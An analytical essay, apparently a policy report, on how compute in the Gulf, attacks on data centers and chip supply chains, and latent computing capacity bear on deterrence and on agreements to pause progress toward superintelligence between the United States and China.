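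Saudi power plans are far ahead of chip purchases. In November, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW, enough for 40 times as many chips (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). Grid connections take longer to obtain than chips, so there is reason to secure them first even without plans for a rapid expansion. Saudi Arabia also can't fill the halls without American permission.

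The table shows who has each kind of control. The entries for power and seizure are inferences from where the sites are.

| Kind of control | Stargate UAE | Humain's sites | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | Probably G42 | Humain, at least for the chips it buys | Choosing the customers, within the export conditions |
| Operating them | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain and its customers | Deciding what the chips do each day |
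| Making the law | UAE for the site, United States for chip exports | Saudi Arabia for the site, United States for chip exports | Demanding data, forbidding some uses |
| Supplying power | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Stopping all work within minutes |
| Seizing the site | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Taking the chips |

In a rush to build superintelligence, the US government could order OpenAI and Oracle to use the Abu Dhabi chips for a national project, but the UAE could stop this by cutting off the power. The UAE could also seize the data center and end up with working chips without US consent, though the operators might delete their models before soldiers reached the servers.

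### Conditions on the chips

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," without describing them. At about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 35,000 chips would draw roughly 74 MW, about a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance (KFGO).

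In July 2026, the United States gave the UAE much easier access to AI chips by moving it into the group of countries that receive the most favorable treatment under American export rules. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE government, G42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI no longer need licenses for AI chips there. However, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, American officials must approve each recipient by name, so Washington can still choose who gets the chips.

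The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran. In return for chips, the UAE had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) nevertheless calls it unclear what the United States got for the July concession.

### What the host gains

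A host country could gain leverage over the companies that depend on its sites, a chance to build superintelligence itself, or just rental income and better AI services.

Brookings warns that because large data centers are so expensive to move, host states could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. For the United States as a whole, this leverage is small so far. If American compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 75 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, and the full Stargate UAE would add less than 3 percent to that. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the planned AI capacity of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 GW. At the pace SemiAnalysis projects for 2030, American data centers would add that much in five or six weeks.

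A single company could be much more exposed. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If its compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, Stargate UAE could provide about a fifth of the company's compute in early 2028. A threat to cut the power would then worry OpenAI far more than it worried the Pentagon.

The UAE would have to give up a lot to use this leverage. The Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, which Washington could freeze. The UAE also needs American suppliers for new chips. Gulf governments took over their oil fields from Western companies in the 1970s and kept pumping for decades, but AI chips are outdated within a few years. A host that seized them would have an asset that was losing value and no legal way to replace it.

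For the same reason, a host could attempt a dash by converting existing compute but could hardly add more. The example project described earlier needed 72 million H100-months of effective work. The UAE would need about 36 months to complete it with the first stage's 253,000 H100 equivalents, assuming no new chips and software efficiency that triples each year. If the full gigawatt already existed, the UAE would need 16 months. An American developer with a tenth of its country's compute would finish in less than 10 months, before Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to be ready.

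The UAE has researchers who train their own models, and stealing OpenAI's would shorten the path to superintelligence. But there is little sign that the UAE or Saudi government is aiming to build it quickly. A Saudi official told a conference in 2025 that the kingdom hoped to build artificial general intelligence by 2050.

For now, both countries mainly host foreign companies' data centers and buy their AI services. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project a way to build "sovereign AI capability," but the benefits it describes are nationwide access to ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's tools in government, health care and other fields. G42's chief executive talks about exporting AI services. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

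### Embassies, locks and off switches

Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies" to reassure foreign customers. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes them as arrangements that let a foreign government or company keep its data and systems under its own country's law, wherever the data center is. Estonia has had a similar arrangement since 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to store backups of its state records there.

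A digital embassy could stop a host's courts from demanding OpenAI's data, but it would not protect the data center from the host's army. In 1979, international law clearly protected the American embassy in Tehran, but militants held its staff hostage for over a year with the Iranian government's support.

The United States protects its nuclear weapons in Europe physically as well as legally. In 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found allied fighter jets armed with American bombs and little to stop the pilots from taking off except a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in 1962. American troops still guard the roughly 100 bombs in Europe, and an ally that stole one would also need a code to set it off.

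A host country still had some influence over weapons in American custody. During the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, the Turkish government cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where analysts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The base ran on generators for about a week. Turkey could also close the base's gates, but it could not use the bombs.

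Nobody has built an equivalent lock for AI chips. An American operator could delete its models remotely or keep their decryption keys in the United States, and Nvidia could refuse software updates and repairs. But someone with physical possession of the chips could still use them to run or train another model. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless the manufacturer renews their permission every few weeks. Nvidia opposes this. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors, it said its chips have no "kill switches" and should not have them.

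A remote lock would make the Abu Dhabi chips much more clearly American capacity, but less attractive to a host that wants AI it can rely on in a dispute with Washington. CSIS considers China a viable alternative supplier for both Gulf countries, although Chinese chips are weaker. Hackers who found a way to trigger the lock could also disable American data centers that used the same chips.

### Chinese companies' chips abroad

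Chinese companies also use chips in other countries, which they own through foreign subsidiaries or rent from local data centers. American export rules now cover both arrangements. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that sellers need a license to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even if the chips never enter China (Mondaq).

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Together with Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, this implies that China remotely uses very roughly half a million H100 equivalents abroad, on top of the 2 million or so in China.

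Beijing could not count on the chips that Chinese companies use abroad in a dash to superintelligence, because the host government could disconnect them within hours and Washington could press it to do so. Models trained on those chips could still shorten a later dash inside China, because they are easy to copy home. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Cutting off a Chinese company's foreign compute would prevent future training there but would not recover the models it had already trained.

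The UAE has promised to prevent this by vetting the Abu Dhabi campus's customers. It especially needs to reassure the US government because G42 once used Chinese technology and gave it up only under American pressure.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the UAE and Bahrain. Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the buildings' structure and interrupted their power. Water from fire suppression systems then damaged some of the equipment.

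Accounts differ on how many sites Iran hit in March. Brookings counts three damaged facilities, while Soliman writes of two data centers "in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain." Atalan, who gives the most detailed account in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, reports that drones struck two facilities in the UAE directly and that a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Soliman's figure doesn't match the two direct hits, which were both in the UAE, but it would make sense if he was counting AWS's cloud regions, since there is one in each country.

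In April another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain. In Dubai, debris from an intercepted weapon slightly damaged an Oracle building. A count that includes these incidents could reasonably reach four or five attacks, which is consistent with the figure of three for March.

Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Axios reported that state media later listed "enemy" infrastructure connected to American companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and Palantir. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site, whose location was not public, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters; it is near an air base that hosts American troops (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI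 data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)).

Amazon's website still reported disrupted cloud services in the region in September, more than six months after the first attack. The disruption wasn't necessarily a complete outage for all that time, and the April strike and continuing danger presumably delayed repairs.

### After the attacks

Some customers moved their work elsewhere. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity within a couple of weeks. He expected the war to delay Gulf projects and spread them out rather than end them, which is roughly what has happened. Brookfield, a large investment firm, confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar, and Humain signed its loans and its deal with Nebius in the autumn.

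Six people told Reuters that UAE officials were revising the design of the country's campus. Four of them said that a network of sites across the country would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

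Air defenses and buried data halls would make the UAE's intentions harder to judge, because the threat from Iran would be an obvious reason to build them.

Soliman is optimistic about defending the sites. By May 6, Iran had launched 5,208 drones during the war and 253 of them had hit something, so about 95 percent had failed. But a defense that works this well for a country may not be enough for one building. If 20 drones attacked a data center and each had a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one hit would be:

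1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 63%

With 50 drones it would be 92 percent. The formula treats the drones' chances as independent, and one hit might do little harm.

The attacks showed that a regional power can damage an American company's data centers and disrupt its services for months. They are much weaker evidence about an attempt to stop a rush to build superintelligence. Iran hit commercial cloud sites, none of which is known to have housed a cluster for training leading AI models. Iran was also retaliating in a war that had already begun, so its decision is little evidence of whether a government would start a war to prevent superintelligence.

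A foreign site may be a more tempting target than a domestic one. A government that feared nuclear retaliation for bombing Tennessee might accept the smaller risk of bombing Abu Dhabi, which would be an attack on a non-nuclear state as well as an American company. According to Brookings, large training clusters abroad could lead to new American commitments to defend them. Without such a commitment, compute in the Gulf would be among the first the United States could lose in a dash to superintelligence, and the UAE would bear much of the danger of a project it didn't control.

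## How far an attack would set a country back

A country's latent capacity includes its ability to rebuild. Even if an attack destroyed most of its AI chips, it would keep its researchers, copies of its models, and any factories and building sites the attacker had spared. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. Unless the attacker also prevented rebuilding, the attack would only delay the country's path to superintelligence.

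### Replacing lost chips

If American compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, more than four-fifths of what the country will have in two years does not exist yet. Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the installed chips, but new ones keep arriving on the schedule planned before it. If the country's compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of g each year, it returns to its old level after:

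t = ln(1 + f) / ln g years

If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute, and that compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would return to its pre-attack level in about eight months, provided it kept adding new compute as planned. After two years, it would have 86 percent of the compute it would have had without the attack.

The new chips would need buildings and power. Many could go into halls already under construction if the attacker hadn't damaged them. Replacing destroyed transformers could take three or four years, but a country with spare power equipment in storage could rebuild sooner.

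Chip factories are harder to replace. A new one takes two to four years to build and needs working suppliers. According to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making semiconductors can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The lack of a single input can halt production.

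### A simulation of strikes

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long the United States and China could delay each other's progress toward superintelligence by destroying compute. It has four main inputs:

- **A compute target.** The author took the effective compute needed for two milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, from the AI Futures Project.
- **National compute.** A forecast of global growth, combined with Epoch AI's data on clusters, gives each country's supply. China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off smuggling and remote access.
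- **Software progress.** More compute leads to better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to reach the target.
- **The attack.** It varies in how much compute it destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, and whether it continues.

The delay is the extra time a country needs to reach the target after an attack. The author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years for extensive attacks. In these estimates, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

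| Attack | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of installed compute, once | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| Chip supply chain only | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but far less if the attack comes late |
| Both | Not much more peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delays |

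The earlier formula for breakout time shows why attacks on chip factories matter most at the beginning. An American developer with a tenth of the country's 30 million H100 equivalents would take 22 months if the example project needed ten times as much work as first assumed. Destroying 90 percent of the country's chips on the first day would add less than two months, while stopping all new deliveries would add a year. With the original requirement, each would add about three months, because the developer would already have most of the chips it needed.

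Attacking the supply chain early delays a country the longest, but the attacking government would then have the least evidence that superintelligence was close, and would struggle to justify such a serious step. If it waited for better evidence, it would have to attack the data centers as well.

The simulation's author estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen sites and considers a Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible. China would have to destroy more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to fight far from home. If it damaged the factories that supply American companies, it would also lose chips that it imports or smuggles. American retaliation could then leave China further behind.

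### Pooling what survives

The attacked government could also give its surviving chips to one project. In the simulation, the leading company receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all new chips, and uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and the supply chain. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company could have more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into creating the national project that China feared.

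A rough check with the breakout formula gives a similar result. The table uses the original example project and assumes that software efficiency triples each year. It also assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year unless the attack stops deliveries.

| Attack on the first day | Time with 10% of national compute | Time with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 90% of chips destroyed | 12.9 months | 5.6 months |
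| New deliveries stopped | 12.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Both | 34 months | 13.5 months |

The combined attack, which destroys chips and disrupts deliveries, delays a developer with 10 percent of the country's computing capacity by about two years. If the government responds by pooling 90 percent of the remaining capacity for the developer, the delay falls to four months. If the attack destroys chips but doesn't disrupt deliveries, pooling lets the developer finish four months earlier than it would have without an attack.

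A government that had already pooled its compute would not have this reserve. The combined attack would delay its dash by more than 11 months, from 2.2 months to 13.5. Sabotage could therefore delay a national dash more than it would delay commercial development, if the attacker noticed the dash in time. China may use up its reserve early. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese developer can stay close to the American ones.

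### Would investors pay to rebuild?

The simulation assumes that companies keep investing as planned during and after an attack. Its author doubts that private investors would, and leaves open whether the government would replace their money.

Investors are already nervous about AI spending. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) describe a market crash in November 2026 that wiped out about $3 trillion. They point out that AI stocks had begun falling earlier because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending, although some commentators blamed the midterm elections for the crash. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

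The risk of attack would make the investment even less attractive. A financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If investors' fear of an attack halved chip deliveries, the United States would need more than 13 months to replace a 90 percent loss, compared with eight on the original schedule.

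The government could probably afford to fund the rebuilding. At about $10.7 million per megawatt, new data center halls for 27 million H100 equivalents would cost roughly $240 billion. The chips would cost more than the halls, but the largest technology companies already spend well over twice that $240 billion on clusters in a year. The government would also have a strong reason to pay if it believed a rival had attacked to prevent American superintelligence.

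### Would software make up the loss?

The simulation's three-year limit on late delays depends on AI speeding up its own development. If the speedup is very large, chips matter less. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute during the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At that pace, two months of software progress could make up for a tenfold loss of chips.

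However, automated researchers run on the same chips that the attack destroys. Losing 90 percent of them would slow software progress about 25-fold (10^1.4) if Chan and colleagues' average estimate of how much extra research labor helps (λ = 1.40) is correct. That estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that an attack during a software-driven acceleration could do more damage than the lost hardware alone would imply.

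Pooling would again limit the damage. A company that had 10 percent of the country's compute before the attack, and received 90 percent of the tenth that survived, would have nearly as many chips as before. It could continue its research at almost the same pace, but every other user of AI in the country would have to share the few chips left.

If the acceleration never happens, an attack could gain more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold difference in compute with a lead of one to two years. Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips would cut its compute tenfold, but only until new chips arrived.

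### What survives besides hardware

Because the simulation covers only attacks on compute, it could overstate or understate the delay. A broader attack that also disrupted power supplies or research teams might cause a longer delay. Repairs can be slow even after limited damage, as Amazon found in the Gulf in 2026.

On the other hand, an attack on buildings doesn't remove what researchers have learned, and copies of their models would let them resume from an advanced stage. Wildeford and Delaney also point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states can steal models. A country that had lost most of its own progress could recover some of it from a rival.

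### Delay as a basis for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such deterrence assumes successful intervention would forestall AI smarter than humans. If the simulation is roughly right, each attack would do so for a few years. A determined government could keep rebuilding, so its rival would have to keep attacking a nuclear-armed state.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years" until governments establish a deterrence regime they can verify, and they do not think it has to do more. A delay of one to five years fits this aim. The simulation's author is pessimistic about missile strikes but does not reject AI deterrence in general.

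A threat of delay may not persuade a government to refrain from a dash for superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state gives up its program if it obeys the threat but only risks losing it to sabotage if it doesn't, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that defied the threat would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its defiance would confirm its hostile intentions.

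They could also have answered that the chips are commercially valuable. If 27 million H100 equivalents could earn $2 an hour each, losing them would cost the economy about $470 billion a year. A government that began a dash on commercial hardware would therefore risk much more than the dash itself. This would matter less to a leader who expected superintelligence to bring far greater wealth.

The time gained may also be less useful than it appears. Supporters of sabotage want time to make AI safer or to negotiate, but an attacked state would probably move its research into protected sites under military control and look for ways to defeat the next attack. It would also have less reason to treat the attacker generously if it built superintelligence first.

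### Cyber operations and sanctions

MAIM's defenders can also point out that states could repeat cyberattacks, and that the longest delays in the simulation came from continuing attacks. The usual objection is that each attack exposes the flaw it used, which the victim then repairs. The victim may also disconnect its most important clusters from outside networks.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber campaigns run by AI could outpace repairs, so damage normally considered reversible would become lasting. That would strengthen MAIM considerably. But a state close to superintelligence would probably have better AI than its rivals for finding and fixing its own flaws. Cyber sabotage might then work best for the leading state, which has the least need for it.

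Sanctions can reduce a country's future compute much as attacks on its chip factories would. The AI Futures Project expects that China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covers key equipment and components could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s. Sanctions and attacks on factories are both most effective before the target country has installed the chips it needs.

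China has much less ability to use sanctions this way against the United States. It dominates the processing of rare earths and other critical minerals, but American companies could replace some of that supply from Australia, Canada or domestic mines. Sanctions therefore help the country that is already ahead, whereas MAIM is supposed to let a country that is behind restrain the leader.

### Bargaining over the time gained

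The weaker state may get more from threatening an attack than from carrying it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the government, builds AI that can automate almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic benefits.

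*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from exercising restraint, because a preventive war with a peer or near-peer would probably be extremely damaging to it.

A pause would lose much of its value if companies kept installing chips, since a developer would resume work with more compute than it had when it stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds this into a model of the last stage of AI development, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives the effect exactly. For a pause that starts today and lasts δ years, the result is:

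e^(γt′) = e^(γt) + e^(γδ) − 1

Here t is when the developer would have reached a milestone without the pause, t′ is when it reaches the milestone with the pause, and γ is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year (γ = 0.916), a one-year pause delays a milestone by six months if it was one year away, and by less than three months if it was two years away.

The formula assumes that only total research compute matters and that the developer devotes the same share of its chips to research afterwards. Still, it shows why a very fast dash to superintelligence could follow if an agreement to leave chips idle broke down. The two governments would also have to limit new chips to preserve the time they had gained. The United States would find that harder to accept than a pause, because it would be giving up far more planned growth than China would.

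## Whether latent compute makes deterrence steadier

A government with a large stock of commercial chips could use them to start a dash to superintelligence or to respond to a rival's. Nobody knows whether such stocks make a dash less likely. Strategists have argued over a similar question about nuclear weapons since the 1980s, and some countries have been able to build a bomb for decades without doing so. The most detailed treatment of the question for AI is an economic model published in November 2026.

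### Factories that deter factories

In 1984 the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers abolish their weapons and deter one another with the ability to rebuild them. Michael Mazarr, the RAND researcher who has since criticized MAIM, proposed a version in 1995 that he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Governments would ban assembled weapons but keep the materials, parts and trained staff needed to reassemble them at short notice. A cheater would have little to gain, because its rivals would start rebuilding as soon as they noticed.

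Latent compute could work the same way. Suppose two countries could each finish a dash to superintelligence in 3.5 months, and one of them starts. If the other notices after two weeks and starts at once, it finishes two weeks behind. If it waits another month to confirm the warning, it finishes six weeks behind. The first country's lead is only as long as its rival's delay, and it has started a race that could end badly for both. Unless a lead of a few weeks is decisive, the first country would have done better to hold back.

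The argument holds only if the two countries have similar capacity, and the United States and China do not. In the earlier example, half of American compute could finish the project in 3.5 months, while half of China's would take at least 15. The United States could ignore a Chinese dash for 11 months and still finish first, but China could not counter an American dash by starting its own. Latent compute therefore discourages a Chinese dash much more than an American one.

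Finishing second could also be worse in AI than in a race to rebuild bombs. A country that completes its first few bombs a month after its rival can still threaten terrible retaliation. But if the rival reaches superintelligence a month early, it could use that month to disable the other country's project and keep it from ever finishing.

The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, thought that even latent nuclear deterrence would be dangerous. In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he predicted that a dozen or so disarmed countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly and to strike one another's nuclear facilities first. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. Whoever rebuilt a few weapons first could use them to coerce the others or stop them from catching up.

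Mazarr's balance holds only if the capacity to rebuild would survive an attack, and large AI data centers are hard to hide and expensive to protect. In the earlier calculation, destroying 90 percent of a country's chips and stopping new deliveries lengthened a pooled dash from 2.2 months to 13.5 months. A government that thought a race was about to begin would therefore have a reason to strike first. But the United States and China, unlike Schelling's disarmed countries, still have nuclear weapons, which make bombing each other's data centers far more dangerous.

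### How latent nuclear states have fared

Several governments have believed that latency protects them. Fuhrmann (2024) describes a group of Americans who visited North Korea before its first nuclear test. Their hosts handed a glass jar of plutonium to one of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They told the group they had now seen North Korea's deterrent, though nobody had shown them a weapon. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 asserted that latency increased the country's bargaining power.

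To test such beliefs, Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites, from laboratories to commercial plants. He then examined how similarly pairs of rival countries voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, and how this changed after one of them acquired the technology. He compared the change in each pair with the change in similar pairs in which neither country had acquired it.

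The result depended on what the latent country's leaders seemed to want. Fuhrmann calls a nuclear program unrestrained if the leaders have decided to build a bomb, give the work high priority, have broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. All other programs are restrained, even if officials sometimes mention the nuclear option.

| Latent country's program | Change in how similarly the rivals voted | Other effects |
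|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 8 to 12 percent more similar, for at least six years | Fewer crises, and rivals less likely to build a bomb |
| Unrestrained | 10 to 32 percent less similar | Less reliable deterrence, arms races, and a risk of preventive attack |

Votes at the United Nations are a weak test of deterrence, since two countries can vote alike and still prepare for war. Worsening relations with a rival may also lead a government to race for a bomb, in which case the race did not cause all of the decline in relations. Matching each pair of countries with similar pairs reduces this problem but can't remove it. Fuhrmann supplements the statistics with 20 case studies.

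The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more doubtful that latency alone makes a country safer. Their 2017 article, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, weighs any deterrent effect against the foreign pressure that sensitive nuclear plants attract. Their doubts are compatible with Fuhrmann's finding. If restrained and unrestrained programs have opposite effects, a study that combines them may find little benefit.

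It is unclear where American AI would fall in Fuhrmann's classification. The government has not decided to build superintelligence, which suggests restraint, but it encourages companies that openly intend to build it. A rival that doesn't distinguish between the companies and the state could reasonably regard American AI development as unrestrained.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran is the most recent test of latent deterrence. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, anyone who attacked it would be foolhardy. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but had failed to convince its enemies that it would stop short of a bomb. Iran could still threaten to build one after an attack, if its enemies believed that enough centrifuges and uranium would survive. Alternatively,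 it could leave them unsure whether it already had a bomb.

Israel attacked two months later, and the United States joined in. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs by the earlier calculation, so its deterrent should have been near its strongest. The two countries attacked even though American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

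In the months after the strikes, inspectors could not verify where the enriched uranium was. This was the kind of uncertainty that deterrence by doubt relies on, but it did not prevent the American and Israeli bombing that began in February 2026.

The failure fits Fuhrmann's theory, which predicts a risk of preventive attack when a country's enemies believe it is racing for a bomb. It also shows that his condition of restraint can be hard to meet, because the enemies decide whether a program looks restrained. Latency may still have protected Iran for a time. Its main enrichment plant became public in 2002, and no one bombed it for more than two decades. But its enemies also had other options during that time, including sanctions, cyberattacks and the 2015 agreement, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay was due to fear of an Iranian bomb.

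For AI, the main warning is about a state that keeps expanding its computing capacity while insisting that it has no plan to use it for superintelligence. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had no convincing civilian purpose, so attackers could treat it as evidence that Iran intended to build a weapon. Commercial data centers have an obvious civilian purpose, which may make them less provocative but also makes it harder for a state to show that it is holding back.

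### How fast a follower could catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, examines whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The leader starts six months ahead of the follower. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and companies keep installing chips. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

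The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research closes part of the gap at a constant speed, a. It also learns from the leader's existing methods, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap in capability, then while the leader stands still:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

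The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Setting the right side to zero and solving for the time gives:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time in months, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lag. Diffusion provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. The follower then has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own, slower research.

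More chips make that research faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of research, so the follower's research speed doubles each year. If the follower waits a year before breaking the agreement, a is twice as large, u falls to 1.95, and the formula gives 8.2 months. After a two-year wait, it gives 5.2 months. The paper's fuller model also lets compute grow while the follower is catching up and speeds up research as the follower's AI improves. This model gives 12 months if the follower breaks the agreement at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

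The capability gap stays the same, but the leader's time to respond shrinks by more than half. A government that tracked only the quality of its rival's models would miss this change.

### When cooperation stops paying

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The model assigns these payoffs to each country, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Payoff |
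|---|---|
| It breaks the pause and its rival does not respond in time (B) | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while its rival breaks it | 0.6 |

Suppose monitors would discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, and the victim has w months to respond. The chance that the program escapes discovery during that window is e^(−mw). If monitors do find it, the victim restarts its own program and both countries race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as:

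C ≥ [1 − e^(−mw)] · R + e^(−mw) · B

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

A shorter window thus requires more monitoring. But monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. That is enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than accept the monitoring they need.

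If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough. Cooperation would then last through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, when too little time would remain for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart its program after discovering cheating, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

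The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating in this example is surprisingly weak. At the start of the pause, it would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough because success would leave the cheater only 0.7 better off than cooperating, while failure would leave it 1.5 worse off. But few governments would be comfortable with a secret program having a 68 percent chance of success, so they might demand much more monitoring than this minimum.

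### More equal rivals have less time

The follower in the main example depends heavily on the leader's methods. Suppose instead that the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. At the start of the pause, it would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price. At half the price they could reach an agreement, but by the same equations it would last only about five months.

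If the countries have equal capability, a secret program puts its owner ahead immediately, so monitoring can deter such a program only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan calculates that cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead required 12 months of ordinary progress, but could not begin if it required only six.

Equal computing capacity therefore lets each country respond to the other's dash for superintelligence with its own, as virtual arsenals require, but it leaves less time to notice that a dash is under way. When the gap is large, the leader has a long time to notice a dash by the follower, but the follower cannot match one by the leader.

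### What the model assumes

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government would value controlling superintelligence or what monitoring would cost. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and the end of cooperation would move to month 10.8.

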